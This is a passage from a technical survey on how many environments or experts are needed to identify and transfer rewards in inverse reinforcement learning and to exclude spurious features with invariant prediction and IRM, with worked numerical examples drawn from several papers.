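The rank condition for identifying a reward from two experts assumes that the observer knows each expert's exact policy. A real observer sees a finite number of choices, and can at best find a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be badly wrong even when the environments meet the rank condition, so with limited data the environments have to differ by a margin.

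### A reward with the wrong sign

The example again has two rooms and two commands, with γ = 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight λ = 1. One room contains cheese, and the mouse gets a reward of 1 for every step that starts there. The three environments differ in how likely a step is to end in the empty room.

| Environment | Probability that the next room is the empty one |
|---|---|
| C | 0.75, whatever the mouse does |
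| D | 0.25, or 0.25 + β after command 0 in the empty room |
| E | 1 after command 0 in the empty room, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the observer watches the mouse in C and D and concludes that it gets −1 for every step that starts in the cheese room. In C the commands have no effect, so a mouse chooses at random whether it likes cheese or dislikes it, and this negated reward fits the expert's behavior exactly. In D only command 0 in the empty room makes a difference. If β is 0.01, a mouse that likes cheese gives command 0 in that room 49.8 percent of the time, and a mouse that dislikes cheese gives it 50.2 percent of the time. Under the negated reward, the expert's return in D is only about 0.0001 below the best possible.

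C and D meet the rank condition for every β above zero, so an observer who knew the exact policies could identify the true reward. But an observer who counts choices needs to see about 265,000 in the empty room to tell the two mice apart with 99 percent reliability. If β is 0.1, about 2,400 are enough.

The mistake becomes expensive in E. There, a mouse trained on the negated reward gives command 0 in the empty room 96 percent of the time and so mostly stays away from the cheese. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that this loses 4.81 by the true reward, out of a best possible return of about 16.2, entropy bonuses included. (Their printed definition of E puts the exception in the cheese room. That version would lose only about 1.14, so it is probably a misprint.)

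### Two planes that nearly coincide

The shaping terms of an environment form a flat set in the space of rewards, like a plane through the origin. If a candidate reward fits an expert in that environment, its error (its difference from the true reward) lies on the plane when the fit is exact and near it when the fit is approximate. Every such plane contains the constant rewards, so two of them are like two pages of a book, with the constants along the spine. The observer knows that the error is close to both pages and wants to conclude that it is close to the spine.

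How close the error must be to the spine depends on how far the book is open. Suppose the error is within 1 mm of each page. If the pages are at right angles, it is within 1.4 mm of the spine. At an angle θ, the limit is 1/sin(θ/2) mm. When β is 0.01, the angle between C and D is 0.37 degrees, so the error can be up to about 31 cm from the spine. The error of the negated reward lies exactly on C's page and very near D's, but far from the spine.

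With more than two states, the planes become sets with |S| dimensions, and describing how they lie takes several angles, called principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are |S| angles. θ₁ is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The next angle, θ₂, corresponds to the angle between the planes in the two-state case. The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is above zero, however small it is.

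For C and D, θ₂ is 3.8 degrees when β is 0.1 and 36 degrees when β is 0.75, its largest possible value. When β is zero, the commands do nothing in either environment, so the angle is zero even though a step leads to the empty room three times as often in C as in D. Environments can therefore look very different and still be useless as a pair.

### Two experts, any new dynamics

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem turns this picture into a guarantee. Suppose that, judged by the recovered reward, each of two experts is within ε̂ of the best return. Then in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, the best policy for the recovered reward falls at most

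ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

short of the best return by the true reward. The theorem multiplies all returns by 1 − γ, so the loss of 4.81 counts as 0.48.

The constants η and σ convert between losses and distances. Let *d* be the distance between two rewards after subtracting whatever shaping term brings them closest together. The best policy for one reward loses between σ*d*²/2 and *d*²/(2η) when measured by the other. If the experts are within ε̂ of optimal, the error in the recovered reward is therefore within √(2ε̂/σ) of each environment's set of shaping terms. Dividing by sin(θ₂/2) bounds the error's distance from the shaping terms the environments share, and the upper bound on loss converts this distance back into a loss.

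The theorem assumes that the experts' bonus, like entropy, keeps the probability of every action above zero, and that every state takes up at least a share ν of discounted time under any policy. Without the first assumption, the lower bound fails because a reward far from the true one may produce the same behaviour. If the experts are slightly suboptimal, the guarantee includes an extra error term.

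For an entropy bonus, with *H* = 1/(1 − γ), the paper gives

η = λν/*H*² and σ = ν exp(−2*RH*/λ) / (2*D*|S||A|^(2+*H*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, *R* is the largest size a reward can have, *D* is the largest distance between two candidate rewards, and λ is less than *D*. These constants make the guarantee extremely weak. In a two-room world with λ = 1, *R* = 1, *D* = 2 and a random starting room, ε is about 10¹⁸ times ε̂ even if the environments are at right angles. The exponential is mostly to blame. It reflects how rarely an expert with much at stake makes informative mistakes. With Tsallis entropy, a bonus that leaves bad actions more probable, the exponential disappears and the factor falls to about 2 × 10¹².

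Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and leave open whether they can be improved. The theorem is more informative about the angle. Other things being equal, its guarantee for C and D is about 9,000 times weaker when β is 0.01 than when it is 0.75.

For more than two experts, the theorem uses the largest θ₂ found in any pair of environments. This can miss information that only the full set of experts provides. In the earlier example that needed three experts, every pair has a θ₂ of zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

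### One expert, similar dynamics

When the new environment resembles the expert's, a single expert can be enough. The loss in the new environment is then at most

(2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, *D*² sin²θ_max},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the expert's environment and the new one. Here a small angle helps. A shaping term that goes unnoticed in one environment does little harm in another whose shaping terms are nearly the same. For small changes to the dynamics, θ_max is small as well, because its sine is at most γ*H*√(|S|/|A|) times the size of the change in the transition table.

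More demonstrations from the same expert reduce only the first term in the maximum. When β is zero, a reward recovered in C transfers perfectly to D because the two environments have the same shaping terms. E is at 49 degrees to C, and no number of demonstrations in C would rule out the negated reward that fails in E.

Rolland and colleagues tested a grid world in which full identification was impossible because the state included the wind direction, which the agent can't influence. Yet four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, were enough to find optimal policies for other wind distributions. The experiment used exact policies, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations would be needed.

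### The cost of the search

To find a reward that nearly fits all *K* experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm starts from an arbitrary one. In each round it computes a near-optimal policy for the current reward in every environment and compares how often that policy and the expert take each action in each state. It then raises the reward for actions the experts take more often than the policies do and lowers it for those they take less often. It returns the average of the rewards from all rounds.

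With high probability, every expert is within ε̂ of optimal for this reward after on the order of *K*²/ε̂² rounds. For two experts and an ε̂ of 0.01, that is 40,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, and each round requires solving *K* reinforcement learning problems. Each expert must provide on the order of *K*/ε̂² demonstrations, up to a logarithmic factor.

Combined with the two-expert theorem, this implies that when the environments are similar, and the angle is therefore small, ε̂ must shrink with the square of the angle to keep the final loss fixed, so halving the angle multiplies the required demonstrations by 16. This is probably too pessimistic, since in the two-room example halving β roughly halves the angle but only quadruples the number of choices needed to reject the negated reward.

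Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the predicted effect of the angle in a grid world where, with probability β, wind pushed the agent one extra square. The wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, and was equally strong for both. They set β to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, used from 1,000 to a million demonstrations, and repeated each setting with ten sets of expert data. Stronger wind increased θ₂. As θ₂ grew, the recovered reward came closer to the true one, and policies trained on it did better both in a south wind and in a windless grid with the commands swapped around. These results support the direction of the effect in the theorem, but the experiment didn't test the theorem's constants.

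### When the dynamics are estimated too

So far the observer has known the dynamics exactly. If the observer has to estimate them, random errors almost always raise the rank of a matrix whose rank is too low, so C and D with β = 0 would pass the test on almost any finite sample.

Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank with a margin. Suppose each estimated transition table is within κ of the true one in spectral norm, the largest factor by which the error can stretch a vector. The observer builds the stacked matrix from the estimates and computes its singular values, which measure how close its columns are to being linearly dependent. The smallest is always zero because of the constants. If the second smallest exceeds

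κ√(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

the true environments meet the rank condition. The reasoning is that errors of size κ cannot move any singular value by more than this amount. An observer whose estimates fail the test learns nothing, since the condition may still hold.

They also prove that the number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of κ is of order 1/κ², an improvement on the 1/κ⁴ implied by an earlier result. For C and D with β at 0.01, the second smallest singular value is about 0.0014 and the threshold is 1.8κ, so κ has to be below about 0.0008. By their formula, this takes about 20 million samples with a failure probability of 0.01. Passing the threshold would establish only that θ₂ isn't zero, but the observer can estimate the angle from the same data, with an error in its sine that is at most proportional to the error in the dynamics.

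### Large random environments

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large state spaces don't make all this harder, at least for rewards that depend only on the state. They study AIRL, which trains a network to distinguish an expert's steps from a learner's and extracts a reward from that network. Let **P** be the table of transition probabilities between states when the expert follows its policy. They claim that the reward from a single expert transfers to all dynamics if **P** − *I* has rank |S| − 1, for γ close to 1.

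To see how often this holds, they draw each row of **P** at random, with every distribution over next states equally likely. With high probability, one singular value of **P** − *I* is exactly zero and the others come within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1 as the number of states, |S|, grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. The proof still holds when obstacles set some transition probabilities to zero, provided they affect only a few rows. In simulated mazes, the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers widened.

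The calculation about random matrices may be right, but the claim about rewards is false as stated, and environment C is a counterexample. Its **P** − *I* has rank 1, as required for two states, yet the negated reward fits the expert exactly in C and fails in E. The proof averages over the expert's actions, which discards the requirement that an undetected change to the reward take the same value whichever action the expert chooses. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues instead use a condition that compares the transition tables of different actions. In C these tables are identical, so their difference has rank 0 and C correctly fails the condition. The rank of **P** − *I* shows only whether the states split into separate groups that the expert never leaves.

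Random dynamics would usually pass the correct test as well. If two commands each had their own random table, the difference between the tables would have rank |S| − 1 with probability 1. But its singular values would shrink as the state space grew, and with 2,500 states the largest would be only about 0.06. Either command could lead almost anywhere, so the expert would have little reason to prefer one to the other, and an observer would need more data to learn what it wanted. The proof allows for a few altered rows, but this doesn't cover ordinary mazes, where a step leads only to a neighbouring square and nearly every entry in the table is zero.

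Zhang and colleagues attribute AIRL's poor transfer in earlier studies to the choice of training algorithm. They recommend PPO for recovering the reward and soft actor-critic, which reuses past experience, for training on that reward in the new environment. In three transfers between mazes and two between simulated four-legged robots, this combination performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The comparison varied the algorithms but not the rank, so it supports the recommendation without testing the rank condition.

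## How few environments suffice when they can be chosen?

In the two-room example with a β of 0.01, an observer had to watch about 265,000 choices to tell a mouse that likes cheese from one that dislikes it. The two environments were fixed in advance and together gave almost no information about the mouse's preference. An experimenter who can build the environments may need only a few dozen to measure the reward of every state. Amin and Singh prove this for an experimenter who can set any dynamics on a given set of states and sees the expert's whole policy in each environment.

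### Tournaments and gambles

The algorithm first looks for the states with the highest and lowest rewards. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the mouse stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. If the mouse stays in room 12 when it could move to room 57, then room 12's reward is at least as high. One environment can hold all the pairs at once. With 100 states, seven environments find the best one, narrowing the candidates to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. Another seven find the worst.

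The experimenter then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, the mouse can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. If the mouse declines the gamble at α = 0.5, its present state is worth at least 0.5, so the next environment sets α = 0.25 in that state, which makes the gamble worth 0.75. Each environment halves the range of possible values, and after seven the range is 1/128 wide. The experimenter sets α separately for each state, so all 98 searches run in parallel.

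This makes 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 environments for 100 states and a precision of 0.01. In general, the number is about 2 log₂ *d* + log₂(1/ε) for *d* states and precision ε, which is of order log(*d*/ε). The total would fall to 14 if the two tournaments shared their environments, which is possible because the winners and losers are different states after the first round.

These numbers are small because the experimenter gets many answers from each environment. The gambles alone provide 98 × 7 = 686 yes-or-no answers, one for each of 98 states in each of seven environments. If the experimenter saw only one path per run, each run with a gamble would show the mouse's choice in a single state, and this stage would take 686 runs.

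### Adding a known reward to an unknown one

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the learner a further tool, a known reward added in each task, such as one for parking the car. The person brings the same unknown reward to every task, such as a concern for other drivers, and acts optimally for the sum of the two.

If the learner picks the tasks, one environment is enough. Each task adds a known reward to the unknown reward of each state. In every state, the person can stay or move to a reference state where the total reward is zero, and stays only if the known and unknown rewards add up to at least zero. The learner adjusts the known reward of each state by binary search. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, whether there are 100 states or a million. The number of states no longer matters because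 the learner measures each unknown reward against a known one and doesn't have to search for the best and worst states.

An adversary who picks the tasks can make learning far slower. In this version, the learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person intervenes only if the policy loses more than ε. The person then demonstrates the optimal behaviour, and Amin and colleagues count these corrections. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and encloses the rest in a new ellipsoid, whose volume is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(*d* + 1))), where *d* is now the number of unknown rewards. Since a small region near the true reward always survives, there can be at most

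2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε)

corrections. With 100 states, one of which is the reference, and an ε of 0.01, this is about 164,000.

They also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes, which is roughly 300 in this example. The adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the known reward so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong. Each correction then answers one question about one state, whereas a task the learner chooses answers one question about every state. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at least *d*, so the number of mistakes an adversary can force is uncertain.

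A learner that makes few mistakes has not necessarily identified the reward. If the adversary keeps repeating one maze, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, but it learns nothing about other mazes. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner's estimate is within ε of the true reward once no possible task could lead to another correction, but the learner can't ensure that it reaches that point while someone else picks the tasks.

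They also consider the case where the environment is fixed and the learner controls only the known reward. On the order of *d*² log(*d*/ε) tasks are enough, but the accuracy depends on how much the available policies differ in the states they visit. If the mouse's commands have no effect on the conveyor belts, every policy visits the same states, so no choice of known reward helps.

### When only some mazes can be built

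Few experimenters can freely choose where each action leads. Amin and Singh therefore also study an experimenter who must choose from a restricted set of environments, such as all the mazes that can be made by placing walls on a grid. For each available maze, their greedy rule finds the smallest volume that the expert's behaviour could remove from the consistent set, then picks the maze where that volume is largest.

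The rule works well because experiments have diminishing returns. A maze that would exclude many rewards at the start excludes no more of them later, when earlier mazes may have excluded some already. Suppose the best possible strategy can guarantee to remove a volume *O* with *n* mazes. If greedy selection has removed less than that, some maze must close at least 1/*n* of the remaining gap whatever the expert does, or else *n* mazes could never remove *O*. After *B* mazes the gap is at most *O*(1 − 1/*n*)^*B*, which is no more than *O*e^(−*B*/*n*). It is therefore at most ε once

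*B* = *n* ln(*O*/ε) ≤ *n* ln(*V*/ε),

where *V* is the volume of all the rewards considered at the start.

If ε is 1 percent of *V*, the greedy rule needs at most 4.6 times as many mazes as the best strategy. However, in 100 dimensions this still leaves the rewards poorly determined, because shrinking every reward's range by less than 5 percent is enough to reduce the volume to 1 percent. With scale and shift left free, determining each of 100 rewards to within 1 percent of its range means shrinking the volume by a factor of roughly 10¹⁹⁶, which raises the bound to about 450 times as many mazes. The guarantee is also only relative to the best strategy for the same collection.

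Amin and Singh tested the rule on a 10-by-10 grid where one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter could place walls and saw the agent's whole policy. Exact greedy selection was too hard to compute, so in each round the program drew ten random mazes and used 1,000 sampled reward functions to estimate which maze would remove the most volume. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

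After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. An error of 0.97 is nearly the whole difference between a square worth 1 and one worth 0. Greedy selection reached an error of 0.97 after 16 mazes and was still improving at 25, while the random methods appeared to stall, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 mazes and the best setting of the algorithm. The 21 unrestricted environments would bring the error below 0.1 on this scale, so being limited to walls reduces accuracy.

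### Choosing the maze where the current guess would fail

Choosing environments to remove volume can waste demonstrations on rewards that never affect behaviour in any maze of interest. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) chooses them by regret instead. The observer assigns a probability to each candidate reward and calculates the lowest expected regret that any policy can achieve in each environment. The observer then asks for a demonstration in the environment where this minimum is highest.

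Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the mouse wants the cheese or the corner. If the cheese is in the corner, one policy is optimal for both goals and the regret is zero. If the cheese and the corner are equally far away in opposite directions, any policy loses half the value of reaching the goal in expectation, so the observer picks this maze. The adversary in regret-based training also looks for environments with high regret, but it knows the reward and uses them to test a policy. The observer doesn't know the reward and uses the maze to test its belief about it.

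If the highest regret falls to zero, optimising the average reward under the belief gives optimal behaviour in every available environment. This guarantee covers only rewards that the belief gives some weight, so an observer who ruled out the corner from the start will calculate no regret from ignoring it.

In a demonstration of the method, a maze had three goal squares and strips of lava, and the observer could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava. The observer saw two expert paths in each of three mazes. The mazes the observer chose revealed all three goals and every lava strip. Repeating one maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others. Three randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals either, and in some random mazes the expert couldn't reach any goal.

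Kleine Buening and colleagues then tried an approximate version on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each method learned a reward from 50 demonstrations. Methods that used several environments drew them from a set of 20, which differed in their walls for the maze, or in gravity and the robot's body for the robots. The researchers then tested a new policy, trained on the learned reward, in ten other environments. In the table, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is that of a random policy.

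| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and probably in Swimmer, but the differences in Hopper and HalfCheetah were within statistical error. In those two tasks, all of the gain over a single environment came from having several, while in Swimmer most of it came from choosing them. However, simply imitating the expert scored 130 in Swimmer, so inferring a reward had no advantage there. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

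### A guarantee for choosing from a list

Kleine Buening and colleagues do not prove a bound on how many demonstrations their rule needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for an observer who has a finite list of environments and watches an entropy-regularized expert. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows λ, the weight of the entropy bonus.

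Their rule for choosing environments depends on how much a small change in the reward would alter the expert's behaviour. If a change would alter the behaviour a great deal in some environment, a few demonstrations there are enough to detect it. Adding a shaping term doesn't alter the behaviour, so that environment gives no information about it. For each environment on the list and each possible change, the observer divides the information the environment would provide about the change by the information already collected about it. The observer then chooses the environment with the highest ratio.

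The observer has to calculate this information from an estimate of the reward, which is unreliable at first. In a warm-up phase, the observer therefore goes through the list in rotation, and switches to the rule once every identifiable part of the reward has received enough information. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and each round has a limited number of demonstrations, the learned reward is nearly optimal in every environment on the list. With deterministic dynamics, the loss is at most of order

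λ*d*²/*N*,

up to logarithmic factors, where *N* is the total number of demonstrations and *d* is the number of independent reward parameters that the list can identify.

The length of the list doesn't appear in this bound. If the observer keeps cycling through the list instead, the same analysis guarantees only a loss of order λ*d* times the length of the list, divided by *N*. With 20 parameters and 1,000 environments, that bound is 50 times larger. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce the bound to about a tenth, whereas the algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour needed a hundred times as many for a tenfold improvement in fit.

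The warm-up is the weak point of the guarantee, because the proof requires it to be very long and its length still depends on the length of the list. The paper's formula requires more than four million warm-up demonstrations for a task with ten steps, 20 identifiable parameters, λ = 1, features no larger than 1 and a failure probability of 0.01. Villin and colleagues call the requirement conservative, and in their experiments they set the warm-up to a third of the budget.

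The experiments used lists of 100 random 49-square mazes, where the expert had three goals of different value. Without any warm-up, the rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that rotation reached with 100. The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this best case. With the warm-up, the method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The theorem covers only the version with a warm-up, so the version without one, which did best, has no guarantee.

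The rule often picked mazes in which the expert mouse could not reach any goal. An exactly optimal mouse may do anything in such a maze, so its behaviour gives no information about the rewards. But an entropy-regularized mouse chooses uniformly at random when all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding, so its wandering is evidence that they are.

For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term, which depends on the parts of the reward that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations or a better order of demonstrations won't reduce this term, so the observer has to add a suitable environment to the list. If the expert is slightly suboptimal, its loss adds another error that data can't remove.

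Villin and colleagues measured performance outside the list, using environments with 20 states and random dynamics. After 100 demonstrations in up to ten environments, they recorded the highest loss across 1,000 new ones. When all ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, this loss was 0.182 for a single fixed environment, 0.032 for rotation and 0.029 for their rule without a warm-up, so having several environments mattered much more than choosing among them. Choosing helped mainly when some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual. The loss was then 0.244 for the fixed environment, 0.196 for rotation, 0.165 for the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.126 for Villin and colleagues' rule.

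### Testing a goal without recovering it

A designer who knows the intended goal may only need to check whether an agent's goal is acceptable. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this check to a driving test, which one person can write once and give to every candidate. They call an agent exactly aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal for the designer's reward from every state.

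The test assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of *k* features the designer also knows. The designer computes an optimal policy for the intended reward, then compares each optimal action with each worse one in the same state. The optimal action must always have a strictly higher value under the agent's reward, assuming the designer's policy is followed afterwards. If this holds, every policy that is optimal for the agent's reward is also optimal for the designer's. Requiring a strictly higher value excludes constant rewards.

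In the open grid with the cheese 18 squares farther away than the corner, a mouse that values the corner 10 percent as much as the cheese passes, because it always walks to the cheese. The designer doesn't need to find out whether the figure is 10 percent or zero. The same mouse would fail in the maze where longer walls lowered the limit to 4 percent, so a pass is valid only for the environment the designer based the test on.

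Failing, however, doesn't prove that the agent is misaligned. Suppose the designer likes rooms *x* and *y* equally and room *z* less, while the agent prefers *x* to *z* and *z* to *y*. If all three are one step away, the agent goes to *x*, which is optimal for the designer. But it fails the comparison between *y* and *z*.

The number of questions needed depends on what the designer can ask. In the last column, the agent is a mouse whose reward has three features, and each of its steps can end in one of at most two squares.

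| Question to the agent | Number of questions | For the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| What are your feature weights? | 1 | 1 |
| What is the reward in this state? | at most *k* | 3 |
| What is the value of this state or action? | at most *k* × (possible next states + 1) | 9 |
| Which of these two paths do you prefer? | logarithmic, for randomly generated paths | depends on the maze |

A few comparisons between paths can be enough if they are well chosen. Brown and colleagues describe a grid with a goal, land and water, where two comparisons are enough to test any rational agent that uses these features. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the other that it prefers land to water.

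Exact verification is impossible if the designer can only ask which action the agent would take in a given state, because an agent that chooses at random may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. Brown and colleagues therefore tested several ways of choosing which states to ask about. On random grids, the most accurate method was almost always right. It took states from demonstrations that would teach the designer's reward to a learner.

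Another experiment used a driving simulator to test the case in which the designer can't write the reward down and can only compare pairs of paths. A program collected such comparisons from a simulated person and kept the ones that weren't redundant. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons collected. With comparisons from real people, a pilot test was right 72 percent of the time.

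A tester who fully controls the dynamics needs only two environments, however many states there are. Brown and colleagues prove that the agent's complete policies in these two determine whether it is aligned, within a tolerance, in every environment with the same states and reward. Amin and Singh's gambles suggest how this is possible. The designer already knows what each state should be worth, so the tester doesn't have to search for those values. For each state, one environment can offer a gamble slightly better than that state, and the other a gamble slightly worse. An agent that accepts all the better gambles and declines all the worse ones must value every state about as the designer does, unless it is indifferent to everything.

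For 100 states, this replaces 21 environments with two. The tester must still see what the agent would do in all 100 states, and can generalize from the two environments to all others only by assuming that the agent is rational. A trained network that follows no single reward could pass in both environments and still run to the corner in a third.

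## How many environments does it take to exclude spurious features in linear models?

A classifier that looks for cheese in photographs of mazes may rely on the lamp instead, just as the mouse may run to the corner. Because the lamp's relation to the label differs between collections of photographs, the designer can look for a rule that holds in the same way in all of them. Depending on the method and its assumptions, excluding every spurious feature from a linear model can take as few as two collections, or more collections than there are spurious dimensions.

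### Keeping only what stays the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the fact that a variable still depends on its direct causes in the same way when an experimenter interferes with the system but leaves that variable's own mechanism alone. The method tests every possible set of features. In the linear model, a set passes if the same coefficients predict the target in every environment, with errors that are independent of those features and have the same distribution everywhere. The method keeps only the features that all the passing sets share.

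The direct causes always meet this condition if no environment interferes with the target itself. So if the test wrongly rejects a correct set at most 5 percent of the time, there is at least a 95 percent chance that everything the method keeps is a direct cause. The observer doesn't need to know what differs between the environments.

This guards against including false causes, but it can still miss true ones. If all the environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every set of features passes, including the empty one, so the method keeps no features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives an example in which the first of two features and the pair are both invariant across two environments, but only the first feature alone remains invariant when a third environment is added. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes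 are the unique smallest invariant set, but only under conditions on the environments. In simulations with 20 variables and two to ten environments, *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) found that more environments substantially reduced the error in estimated coefficients.

Two environments can be enough to separate the invariant features from any number of spurious ones. For linear models, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) state the condition in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. Any set of features that includes a harmful spurious feature must have different best-fitting coefficients in at least two environments. A spurious feature is harmful if it helps to predict the error left by the invariant features.

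The obstacle is computation. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of features has the same non-zero coefficients in two given environments, even when their condition holds. Earlier methods with good statistical guarantees search through the subsets of features, explicitly or implicitly, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

### One classifier for every environment

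A photograph is not a list of features such as "cheese" and "lamp". It consists of pixels, and many of them may depend on both. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore look for a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features, for which one classifier *w* is the best possible in every environment. Their objective, known as IRM, is to

minimize Σ Rᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*, provided that *w* minimizes Rᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) for this Φ in every training environment *e*,

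where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment *e* and the sum runs over the training environments. Each condition is itself a minimization, which makes the problem hard to solve. In practice, they fix *w* at 1 and add a penalty that is zero only if rescaling the predictor would not improve it in any environment.

In the example from "Invariant Risk Minimization" (IRM), X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance *s*, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance *s*, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. *s* is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments. The method of Peters and colleagues would reject even X₁ here, because the errors are larger in the second environment. IRM accepts X₁ because the best prediction from it is the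 same in both.

Two environments are enough in this case. For a predictor *a*X₁ + *b*X₂, rescaling brings no improvement when

*s*(*a*² + 2*ab* + 2*b*² − *a* − 2*b*) + *b*² = 0.

If this holds for two values of *s*, the bracket and *b*² must both be zero. The only solutions are *a* = 1 with *b* = 0, which is the invariant predictor, and *a* = *b* = 0, which always predicts zero and has a higher loss.

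The general theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more environments. It covers inputs with *d* dimensions that are linear mixtures of invariant and spurious features, and representations that produce *r* linearly independent features. If such a representation meets the IRM condition in more than

*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

training environments, it meets the condition in every environment. The training environments must also be in linear general position, which rules out coincidences that would make some of their conditions redundant. In the example, *d* is 2 and *r* is 1, so the theorem requires four environments instead of two. With 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions, a representation that keeps 10 dimensions needs 101.

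Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In a simulation with 20 input dimensions, half of them invariant, the formula gives 12 environments, but they trained on only three. IRM still estimated the true weights more accurately than ordinary training did, in most cases by orders of magnitude. The theorem gives only a sufficient number of environments, so it doesn't determine how IRM performs with fewer.

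### A threshold at the number of spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find the exact number of environments needed in a simple Gaussian model. The label *y* is 1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features are normally distributed with mean *y*μ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same in every environment. The *d*_e spurious features are normally distributed with mean *y*μ_e and variance σ_e², which can differ between environments. The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of these features, with unlimited data from each environment.

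If there are more than *d*_e environments, and their means and variances meet mild conditions, every useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint excludes the spurious features. The optimum is then the invariant predictor, the best classifier that uses only the invariant features. If there are *d*_e environments or fewer and their means are linearly independent, the optimum uses spurious features and has a strictly lower training error than the invariant predictor.

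The threshold comes from counting equations. Given the label *y*, a weighted sum of the spurious features, with a unit vector of weights *p*, has mean *y*(*p*·μ_e) and variance σ_e². The best classifier multiplies this sum by 2(*p*·μ_e)/σ_e², so the sum looks invariant if this coefficient is the same in every environment. Each environment therefore supplies one equation. The *d*_e unknowns are the shared coefficient and the *d*_e − 1 parameters that set the direction of *p*. If the means are linearly independent, a solution with a non-zero coefficient exists for up to *d*_e environments.

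With 90 spurious dimensions, the threshold is 91 environments, which is fewer than the 101 in the earlier theorem but still a lot. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more spurious dimensions than invariant ones, and fewer environments than dimensions of either kind.

The researchers tested the threshold with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9 percent accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8 percent as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ordinary training and failed badly when the researchers reversed that relation. With more than six, it did much better under the reversal and came close to the invariant predictor. In a few runs it found the invariant solution with only six environments, perhaps because just one misleading solution remained and the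 optimizer missed it. Training was unstable and often fell back to the ordinary solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty and learning rate.

### A lamp and a door

Two spurious dimensions are enough to show how IRM fails. Suppose three measurements describe each photograph: how much something in it looks like cheese, how bright the lamp is and how red the door is. Half of the photographs in each collection contain cheese, and the cheese measurement averages 0.5 in those and −0.5 in the rest. Given the label, all three measurements are independent and have variance 1.

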